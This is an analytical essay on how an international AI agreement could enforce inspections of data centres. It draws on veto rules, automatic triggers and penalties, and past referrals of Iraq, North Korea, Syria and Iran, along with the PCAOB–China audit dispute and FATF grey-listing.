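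The same problem recurs at later stages. The inspected party must approve the members of the inspection team, although the treaty's technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors to speed this up. Under Article XI, a party with an unresolved concern can ask the Council for help, and the Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The Council then determines whether a violation occurred. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus. This seems to include findings of violation, in which case an accused Council member would have to agree that it broke the treaty. The technical body can have unverifiable chips switched off, but each Council member can veto its decisions, so an accused member could block this too.

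The institute concentrates power in the two countries because it thinks no AI agreement can work without them. They lead in AI, and the institute expects that together they could bring in nearly every other state. It wants a small Council so that the agreement can change quickly. It also wants each power to get the assurance that power needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible. The draft leaves room to add members, and the institute expects that other powerful states may negotiate for a seat.

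These are good reasons to give both countries a large say, but they don't show that each needs a veto over inspections of itself. The draft cites the IAEA's Board as a model for the Council and the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for challenge inspections. A single state can't block a decision in either model. The Council's voting is closer to that of the commissions under the American and Russian START treaties, in which both sides had to agree on everything, so either could also block a decision by not attending. Wasil and colleagues report that disputes under the first START treaty were resolved, but that as of January 2023 Russia had not met for a session of the New START commission since October 2021. It had also halted inspections in August 2022. The State Department could report this to Congress, but the treaty had no higher body that could take the complaint.

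Elsewhere, the draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for a training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations. A veto there errs on the side of caution because it stops a potentially dangerous activity, whereas a veto under Article X stops the check.

Under the institute's proposal, parties accept continuous verification at declared data centres, so inspectors wouldn't need a Council vote to ask for the three missing days of logs. The veto on challenge inspections matters most for undeclared sites. The United States and China would also run their own verification efforts, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. If the Council deadlocked, each would still have its satellites, informants and intercepted communications. A party can also appeal to the Security Council, and the notes to Article XI suggest that the Executive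 Council's recommendations might go there too. But the United States and China both have vetoes there, so an appeal against either would probably be blocked too.

*Article X* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. In a council of two, a majority is still both members. With three members, two could order an inspection of the third, and the change matters more as the council grows. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither version of Article X takes away the inspected state's vote.

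Taking away a member's power to block inspections of itself would solve much of the problem. On a two-member Council, each member could then order an inspection of the other. The first START treaty offers a precedent, since it allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities. Both versions of Article X already cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, which would limit harassment. Either member could still block inspections of its allies, and for those cases a larger council or a stopping rule would work better.

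In urgent cases, the draft lets the technical body's Director-General change a computing threshold immediately, before any vote. The change lasts thirty days unless a Council member vetoes it. Extending this procedure to inspections would help only if the inspected state couldn't use the veto, because otherwise it could block an inspection soon after the Director-General announced it.

### Whether inspectors should judge or only report

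How governments vote also depends on what the inspectors report. If the inspectors report only that three days of logs are missing, governments can argue for weeks about what this means. But if they conclude that the state obstructed the inspection, a government that votes no has to explain why it disagrees with the people who were there.

The IAEA's Statute makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but the Board then acts on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". Both seem to judge compliance, and the text leaves unclear how their judgements relate. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a narrower job after a challenge inspection, because the Convention leaves the finding on compliance to the Council.

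The OPCW has moved beyond this division at least once. Its Investigation and Identification Team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this conclusion as the first time the Technical Secretariat had formally charged a party with breaking the ban on use. The OPCW's Council discussed the conclusion in July 2020 and decided what to demand of Syria.

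The case for letting inspectors judge is that diplomats can otherwise hide behind an ambiguous report, inspectors know the evidence better, and a vote can't change what they concluded. But inspectors need to be let in again next year, and a state that expects an accusation has more reason to keep them out. An inspectorate that gets one accusation wrong may also lose the trust on which all its other reports depend. Some questions are also about the meaning of the treaty, which was negotiated by governments rather than inspectors.

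AI would make the division between technical and political judgments harder to keep, because no list of facts settles whether a capability is dangerous. The division is easier to keep when the question is obstruction. Inspectors can judge what they asked for, what they received and whether the alternatives offered would have answered their question, because these are technical matters they witnessed. Governments should decide whether the state had a good enough reason to refuse and what consequences it should face. An AI agreement could require inspectors to give an opinion on the technical questions and forbid them to give one on the questions left to governments.

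### Inspections that nobody has to request

A voting rule is useless if no state asks for an inspection, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in computing data to trigger one automatically. A global network would collect power-grid readings, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and any telemetry that operators volunteer.

An automatic trigger would have political advantages beyond speed. An inspection prompted by an alarm implies less about the host state than one prompted by a rival's complaint. Governments would also have to settle the rules for the alarm before any of them knew whose data centre would set it off, so they might accept stricter rules than they would in the middle of a dispute.

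The danger is false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating the triggers among the work still to do, and a rough calculation shows how demanding that is. If a country has 200 monitored data centres and a system checks each one weekly, it makes 10,400 checks a year. If 1% of the checks on innocent sites raise an alarm, inspectors face about 104 false alarms a year, or two a week. If there are also three real violations that year and the system catches them all, fewer than 3% of the alarms are real.

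The institute's draft would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in that country. To keep false alarms within the limit, the error rate would have to fall below 0.2%, or about one false alarm per site every ten years. That would be hard to achieve with power-grid data, because a new customer, a hot week or a failed cooling system can make a data centre's power use jump. The operators could make the alarm less sensitive, but then it would miss more violations, and a cheating state that learned the threshold could keep each site just below it.

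An alarm could first trigger an automatic request for an explanation, with the draft treaty's five-day deadline, instead of an immediate inspection. A site that had taken on a new customer, for example, could show the contract. Such requests would resolve most false alarms with little effort. If the site gave no adequate explanation, an inspection would follow unless the council voted to stop it. This would combine the automatic trigger with the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, and no government would have to accuse anyone.

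Withheld records would make a much better trigger than unusual power use. If inspectors ask for nine days of logs, receive six, and are still missing the other three five days later, they can establish this without calibrating a detector. An honest operator may have lost the logs to a disk failure, but it can say so before the deadline and offer other evidence. Someone would still have to judge whether that evidence was good enough, so the trigger can be fully automatic only when the state offers nothing.

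## What happened after referral: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria all obstructed weapons inspectors, and other governments brought each of them before a political body. In most cases, the IAEA's Board reported the state to the UN Security Council. Iraq's obstruction in 1998 went directly to the Council, which had ordered the inspections. The Syrian chemical weapons case ended in the Conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table gives votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

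| Case | What the state obstructed | Time from obstruction to referral | Vote | Cost imposed | Did access improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Entry to nuclear sites | Under a month | Unanimous (Resolution 707) | Existing sanctions continued, with a threat of force | Yes |
| North Korea, 1993 | A special inspection of two waste sites | 51 days | 28–2–4 | None from the Council | Not at the two sites; limited monitoring elsewhere from 1994 |
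| Iraq, 1998 | All new inspections | Five weeks | Unanimous (Resolution 1194) | No more sanctions reviews, then air strikes | No; inspectors stayed out for almost four years |
| Iran, 2006 | An inquiry into undeclared nuclear work | Almost three years | 27–3–5 | UN sanctions, tightened until 2010 | It worsened at first, then improved greatly under a 2015 deal |
| Syria (nuclear), 2011 | Return visits after a bombing | Three years | 17–6–11 | None | Not for over a decade |
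| Syria (chemical), 2021 | A full account of its weapons | About seven years | 87–15–34 | Loss of its vote in the OPCW | Not until the government fell |
| Iran, 2026 | An inquiry into uranium traces, and later access to bombed sites | Six years | 23–3–8 | None beyond sanctions restored in 2025 | Not by the end of November 2026 |

Access improved soon after a referral only in Iraq in 1991, and Iraq had just lost a war.

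### Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), with the rest. Iraq couldn't export oil freely until the Council was satisfied, so it was already losing a lot of revenue when the inspectors arrived.

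In late June, Iraqi guards kept nuclear inspectors out of a military site. A few days later the inspectors caught up with a convoy taking equipment away, and soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed it. The trucks were carrying undeclared machinery for enriching uranium. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July and reported it to the Council. On 15 August the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which demanded full disclosure and unconditional access.

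Iraq still resisted. In September its guards held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team wouldn't give back documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors eventually left with the documents, and over the next few years they dismantled the nuclear programme and oversaw the destruction of large chemical stocks. The referral helped by showing that the Council was united, but it's hard to separate its effects from those of the sanctions and the risk of another war.

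That unity didn't last. In October 1997, France, Russia and China were among five members that abstained when the Council threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban. Iraq expelled the American inspectors within weeks, and on 5 August 1998 it stopped cooperating with new inspections. On 9 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1194, which condemned the decision and suspended the regular reviews of the sanctions. This was a weak penalty, since Iraq had little hope that a review would lift them. Iraq stopped the remaining monitoring on 31 October, backed down in November when the United States prepared to attack, and was soon in dispute with the inspectors again. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and didn't return until November 2002.

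Iraq's refusals in 1998 gave a misleading picture of its weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was a cover for spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. An inspected party with little left to hide can still have strong reasons to refuse, especially if its enemies supply the inspectors.

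### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The IAEA's samples soon suggested that the country had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more times than it admitted. American satellite images showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation. On 9 February 1993 the Director General asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The operator of the hypothetical data centre gives a similar excuse for its three missing days of logs.

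The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, before the month was up, North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. In May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

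The Clinton administration opened direct talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA cut off most technical assistance, North Korea quit the agency, and the United States considered bombing the reactor. That October the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

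IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon until North Korea expelled them in December 2002, but never got their special inspection of the two waste sites. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and the Board reported it to the Security Council again in February. The Council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, after the first North Korean nuclear test. The 1993 referral led to eight years of partial monitoring, but only because the United States offered something in return.

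### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials said it was an unfinished nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the site, allowed one IAEA visit in June 2008, and then refused to let inspectors return or visit three related places. In June 2011 the Board concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared, found Syria in non-compliance and reported Syria to the Council.

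Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the referral, while six voted against and eleven abstained. Requiring a majority of all members would have blocked the referral by one vote, which is a drawback of that rule. The Council took no action. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed couldn't threaten international peace, but accepting that argument would reward a state for clearing away the evidence.

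The chemical weapons case began with more agreement. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from the United States and Russia, and the Council threatened measures if Syria failed to comply. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but by 2014 OPCW staff doubted that it had declared everything.

In 2015 the Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. After the investigators blamed government forces for several attacks, Russia stopped cooperating. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Russia blocked another resolution in April, after a further sarin attack, and vetoed the investigation's renewal that autumn.

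The other parties to the Convention got around the veto in June 2018 by calling a special session of the Conference, which gave the OPCW its own power to identify attackers. In July 2020, after the OPCW's new investigation team had blamed the Syrian air force, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria missed the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to sit on the Council and to hold office.

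No state had lost these rights under the Convention before. But losing its vote at the OPCW put little pressure on a government fighting for its survival, and Syria didn't become more forthcoming. OPCW inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in.

### Iran before the 2015 deal

In 2003 Iran stopped inspectors from taking samples at a workshop where it had secretly tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It let them in that August, after renovating the building. Facing referral, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany in October that it would suspend enrichment, and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to undeclared places.

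The arrangement broke down in 2005. On 24 September, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but deferred reporting it to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to make that report. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol within days.

After the referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When Iran refused, the Council adopted a series of sanctions resolutions. Russia and China voted for every one of them up to 2010. Despite the sanctions, Iran's nuclear programme grew from a test line of 164 centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by 2013.

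In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring in exchange for relief from the sanctions. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, still cites 16 consecutive agency reports that verified Iran's compliance. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring.

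### How snapback turned the veto round

The Western negotiators of the 2015 deal worried that Iran might cheat and Russia would then veto new sanctions. The Security Council therefore wrote a rule known as "snapback" into Resolution 2231. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* sets out the procedure. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old UN sanctions return 30 days later unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.

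A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. So Russia alone can ordinarily block sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to prevent them, and Britain or France alone could veto that resolution.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice in late August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto. A week later Russia and China failed to win a six-month extension, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

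One of snapback's two weaknesses was that governments could dispute who was entitled to use it. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and almost every other Council member refused to recognise the attempt. In 2025 Russia argued that the European governments had also lost the right, through their own violations.

The other was that sanctions need people to run them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) describes a sanctions committee with no chair and a panel of experts that never formed, because Russia and China rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed. The committee had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). Snapback removed the veto over restoring the sanctions, but Russia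 and China could still obstruct their enforcement.

### From the finding of June 2025 to the referral of September 2026

The IAEA had a separate dispute with Iran over uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it, but the timing made it easy for Iran to connect the two.

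*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Persian text of the agency's 13 November 2026 report on the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives a chronology of what followed. The Israeli strikes lasted until 24 June, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections of all declared sites could resume.

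The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to it. Russia, China and Niger voted against. "I'm afraid the resolution will have its own consequences," Najafi told reporters (Dutch Caribbean News, *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*). Iran declared the agreement void the same day, and its foreign minister said Western powers had "killed" it. Iran International reported that some members of parliament were considering withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

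A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board voted 21 to 3 for another resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it, but again didn't refer the case. It referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The last of the 35 members couldn't vote because it was behind on its dues, according to the Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026).

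The Board had taken 15 months to report its own finding. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, and The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting Iran required another resolution. After the 2005 finding, the same step took a little over four months. An AI agreement could avoid this delay by requiring the finding and the report to be issued together.

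Support rose from 19 votes to 23 over those 15 months while opposition stayed at three. Some of the Board's seats go to different countries every year, so the totals don't show whether any government changed its position.

### What the Security Council has done since

By the end of November the Council had held debates on Iran but imposed no new measures. The day after the referral, Western members called for the sanctions committee to resume its work. Russia's ambassador answered that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

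On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for the draft, but Russia and China vetoed it. Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) notes that the sanctions, including an asset freeze and an arms ban, remain in effect. Each government now has to enforce them without UN experts to report who is breaking them.

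On 27 October the Council voted on whether to discuss Iran. The vote was again 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). This time the majority won, because permanent members cannot veto procedural questions such as the agenda. A referral can therefore secure a public hearing even when the accused state's allies are certain to block a penalty.

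Security Council meetings on Iran have achieved little so far. Two earlier meetings, in March and June 2026, ended without a formal outcome, according to Al-Ahed News' *Russia, China Reject UN Security Council Meeting on Iran* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The United States now wants to build a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to Báo Mới's *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân*, which cites the UN's news service. Russia and China couldn't veto such a body, but they could refuse to cooperate with it.

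### Who is to blame for the lost access

Iran's government blames the attacks for the loss of access. Najafi told the Board in November that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He had argued in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran's UN ambassador also complained of a double standard, telling the Security Council in October that the aggressor enjoyed impunity while the victim faced criticism, as quoted in Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026).

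Najafi also asked whether inspectors' findings could help plan the next strikes, pointing to continued American threats and reported American rewards for information about the nuclear programme. Iran says it will judge each inspection request separately, based on security conditions. It also claims a right to suspend its safeguards obligations but says it hasn't used that right. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency can't demand inspections under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

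Western governments reply that Iran is "stonewalling", the word the United States, Britain, France and Germany used at the Board on 19 November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi says inspectors have been ready to return for many months. He also told the Security Council that Iran was withholding access to all the sites that had not been attacked except the Bushehr power plant. The Jerusalem Post reports that he responded to concerns about inspectors' safety by saying they have worked throughout the war in Ukraine, a worse and more constant war zone.

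The Ukrainian comparison covers the inspectors' safety but not Iran's fear of spying. Ukraine wants the inspectors there and has no reason to think their reports will be used to choose bombing targets. Iran has a plausible reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, and that secret is hard to protect through managed access because the location is part of what inspectors need to verify.

The spying argument is weaker for places that Iran's enemies already know about. The IAEA believes that more than 200 of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remain at a single site, and an attacker would learn little about where to aim from inspectors' measurements there. The war also can't explain the Board's original finding, which came the day before the first strike, after the Board had been asking about the uranium traces since 2020. It is fairest to blame the attacks for the initial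 break in inspections, and Iran for the older obstruction and for much of what it has withheld since the inspectors were ready to return.

### Does referral make states cooperate less?

Diplomats who oppose a referral often warn that it will make the state cooperate less with inspectors. The best evidence for this is Iran, which responded to the Board's 2006 vote to report it by dropping the Additional Protocol within days. As a result, inspectors lost access to undeclared places for most of the next decade.

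North Korea announced its withdrawal 20 days before the referral, which makes it a weaker example than it seems. It may have expected a referral, but it was also reacting to the demand for a special inspection, which the Board could hardly have dropped without giving up on the missing plutonium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement after a critical resolution that made no referral, and the return of UN sanctions two months earlier had already put the agreement in doubt.

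Referral made no visible difference in Syria, since access was already poor. The same seems true of Iran in 2026. Iran threatened to retaliate if the Board reported it, but its first response after the vote didn't mention retaliation. In October, Grossi reported constructive talks with Iran about equipment for checking spent fuel at Bushehr.

Comparing access before and after a referral can also mislead, because boards refer states whose cooperation is already collapsing. For example, inspectors might ask for 12 visits a year and get ten in the first year, six in the second and two in the third. The Board then refers the state, and in the fourth year they get none. Access fell by two visits after the referral, but it had fallen by four in each of the two years before.

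The threat of referral may secure more access than referral itself. Iran made its largest early concessions in October 2003, when it was trying to avoid referral to the Security Council, and withdrew the most important of them once that effort had failed. This suggests that a board should set out what a state can do to avoid referral. The board should still be willing to refer, because inspected states would soon learn to ignore a threat that it never carried out.

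Over a longer period, referral gave other governments something to trade for access. In 2015 Iran accepted the closest monitoring it had ever had in exchange for relief from sanctions, including those that followed the 2006 vote. North Korea let inspectors watch its frozen reactor in exchange for fuel and new power plants. In both cases access improved when the state got something in return, and ended after the deal broke down.

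These four countries are also a badly skewed sample. They resisted for years and had enemies willing to bomb them. Romania in 1992 and Libya in 2004 also came before the Security Council for breaking safeguards, but both had disclosed their violations and were cooperating, so the Council had little to do. The cases of South Korea and Egypt never reached the Council. The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states in 2025, and many of their governments may have answered an awkward question because they feared a referral, but there is no record of what they would otherwise have done. The four cases can show how referral fails against a determined state with a powerful backer, but not how often it deters violations or how a company would respond to being referred.

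### The size of the breach and the state's friends

Research comparing responses to breaches of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties suggests that governments tend to follow the treaty's procedure when a breach is large, and to settle small breaches through consultation whatever the treaty requires. They also rarely punish the permanent members of the Security Council or their allies.

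The IAEA did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched only a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. But the IAEA referred Iraq within weeks, because Iraq had a large secret weapons programme and no permanent member of the Council was prepared to defend it.

The treatment of the great powers is more troubling. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The other parties had expected this, and in December 2011 they agreed that destruction could continue past the deadline with regular reports and extra visits. This was a sensible way to get the weapons destroyed, since neither country was hiding its stocks. But a smaller state that had fallen out with all five permanent members would probably not have received the same patience.

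Iran's case shows that other states' willingness to protect a violator can change. Russia and China voted to sanction Iran between 2006 and 2010, but in 2026 they vetoed even the experts who would have monitored the sanctions. By then Iran had far more highly enriched uranium and gave inspectors less access, so the size of the breach can't explain the change. Russia was now fighting a war in which Britain says it has used Iranian-designed drones, and both Russia and China could cite the attacks on Iran as a reason to blame someone else. Designers of an AI agreement therefore can't assume that today's political alignments will hold when the first serious case arrives.

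Referrals as slow as most of these would be a problem even with a friendly Council. In the 454 days between the Board's finding on Iran and Iran's referral, the invented data centre would perform $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations, enough for 15 training runs of the size the operator must declare. In North Korea's 51 days, it could finish one such run and most of a second. Of the seven cases, only Iraq in 1991 moved from obstruction to referral before the chips could have completed a run.

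## Costs that do not need a Security Council decision

A state that is thinking of obstructing inspectors will compare what it could hide with what it expects to pay. Suppose obstruction has an 80% chance of leading to a finding, a finding has a 50% chance of leading to a referral, and the political body has a 30% chance of acting on a referral. If it acts, the penalty costs the state 100. The expected cost of obstruction is then

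$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 100 = 12,$$

and obstruction pays whenever hiding something is worth more than 12. An *automatic consequence* is a cost that follows from a finding or a missed deadline without a further political vote. If every finding automatically cost the state 40, the expected cost would be

$$0.8 \times 40 = 32.$$

The political body would have to threaten a penalty of about 267 to deter as much as the automatic penalty does. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for many others. A modest penalty that is nearly certain can deter more than a severe one that depends on several votes.

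Governments may be less willing to make a finding when they know a penalty will follow, and the calculation doesn't account for this. The accused state's allies would try harder to prevent the finding, and if the probability of a finding fell from 80% to 30%, the expected cost would be back at 12. Automatic penalties therefore work best when the people who make the finding don't answer to the accused state or its allies.

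### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese auditors

The best example of an automatic consequence that worked comes from accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many Chinese companies raised money in New York and kept their listings even though the Chinese government, citing sovereignty and state secrets, wouldn't let the PCAOB inspect their auditors freely.

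In December 2020 Congress penalized the refusal by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, the penalty needs no further vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, must identify the listed companies that use those firms. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, explained that it would ban trading in their shares after three consecutive years without complete access.

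On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB determined that the Chinese authorities' positions prevented it from completely inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021). The determination covered dozens of firms (Flook, 2021, *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*). Hundreds of Chinese companies could have lost their American listings (Compliance Week, *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*).

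China granted access before any ban took effect. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, and PCAOB staff inspected audit firms in Hong Kong from September to November, National Law Review reports. The PCAOB chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. Its inspectors saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed and interviewed the auditors directly, according to TMTPost. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding. Later that month Congress shortened the waiting period for any future ban from three years to two.

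The access seems to have lasted. The PCAOB must reassess it at least once a year, and in December 2025 its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* still listed no determination in effect. It isn't clear whether the 2026 review has changed this. The SEC approved a 2026 PCAOB budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), so inspectors may use their access less.

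Gensler pointed out that the 2022 decision was about access, not the quality of the audits, in which inspectors had found many deficiencies. amuse on X's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, a partisan newsletter article, complains that the PCAOB published only seven inspection reports on Chinese or China-related audit firms in three years, though 47 such firms in China are registered with it. These figures need checking, but the article is right that access does little good if inspectors rarely use it.

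### Why the threat worked

The PCAOB (2022) said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The timing supports this claim, though an agency might be expected to praise the law that gave it power. *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) reports a wait of more than 15 years for full compliance, whereas China signed an access agreement within 20 months of the Act's passage.

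Chinese companies wanted access to American capital markets, which the United States could withhold without any other government's permission. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) called this access "a privilege and not a right". The companies and their investors stood to lose a great deal of money, so they had good reason to press the Chinese government to compromise.

The PCAOB also made the finding itself, using criteria it had adopted beforehand, and China had no seat on its board. This avoided the weakness in the opening calculation, where the accused state's allies could block the finding. The SEC then had to act, so no American official had to decide when to confront Beijing.

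China could see when the trading ban on its companies would start and what would prevent it. It had time to negotiate, and no ban applied while it did. But a promise of access wasn't enough to remove the threat. The PCAOB tested the promise by inspecting two firms before it withdrew the finding, and a new refusal would have restarted the countdown to the ban.

Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for China to open the remaining companies' audits, because it kept some of China's most sensitive papers out of reach. An AI agreement that allowed a similar exit could lose access to the data centres that inspectors most need to see.

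This is one case, and the secrets in an audit file are rarely worth as much to a government as those in a military data centre. An expected penalty of 32 will deter a government that values hiding at 20, but not one that values it at 200, however automatic the penalty is.

### Public lists and private banks

A public list can harm the countries it names even when no law orders a penalty. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and later against the financing of terrorism. FATF publishes two lists of countries that fall short. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their weaknesses under increased monitoring. Those on the blacklist aren't cooperating, and FATF calls on other countries to take measures against them. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea.

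FATF's members usually decide by consensus, but they have put fellow members such as Turkey and South Africa on the grey list. Grey-listing doesn't itself restrict any transaction, but banks may reduce their business with a listed country because checking its customers becomes more expensive and dealing with them looks riskier. FATF's members therefore need to agree to list a country, but they don't need to agree on what the consequences should be.

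Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Many other things affect foreign investment, including interest rates and economic growth, so they used a statistical method called lasso to select which ones to control for.

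Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They used machine learning to compare flows around the time of listing with what other economic conditions would predict. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the 2026 estimate would mean losing $325 million to $650 million in inflows a quarter. The 2021 estimate, also based on quarterly GDP, would mean losing $1.9 billion.

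Part of the gap arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to measure the effect of the listing itself, excluding adjustments that investors made during the preceding evaluation. Some older studies found little or no effect, including one of bank flows in 38 tax havens, but another, based on international payment records, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Countries also get listed because their financial regulation is weak, which may put investors off anyway. Grey-listing probably does reduce inflows, but the 7.6% figure looks too high to use as a forecast for an AI list.

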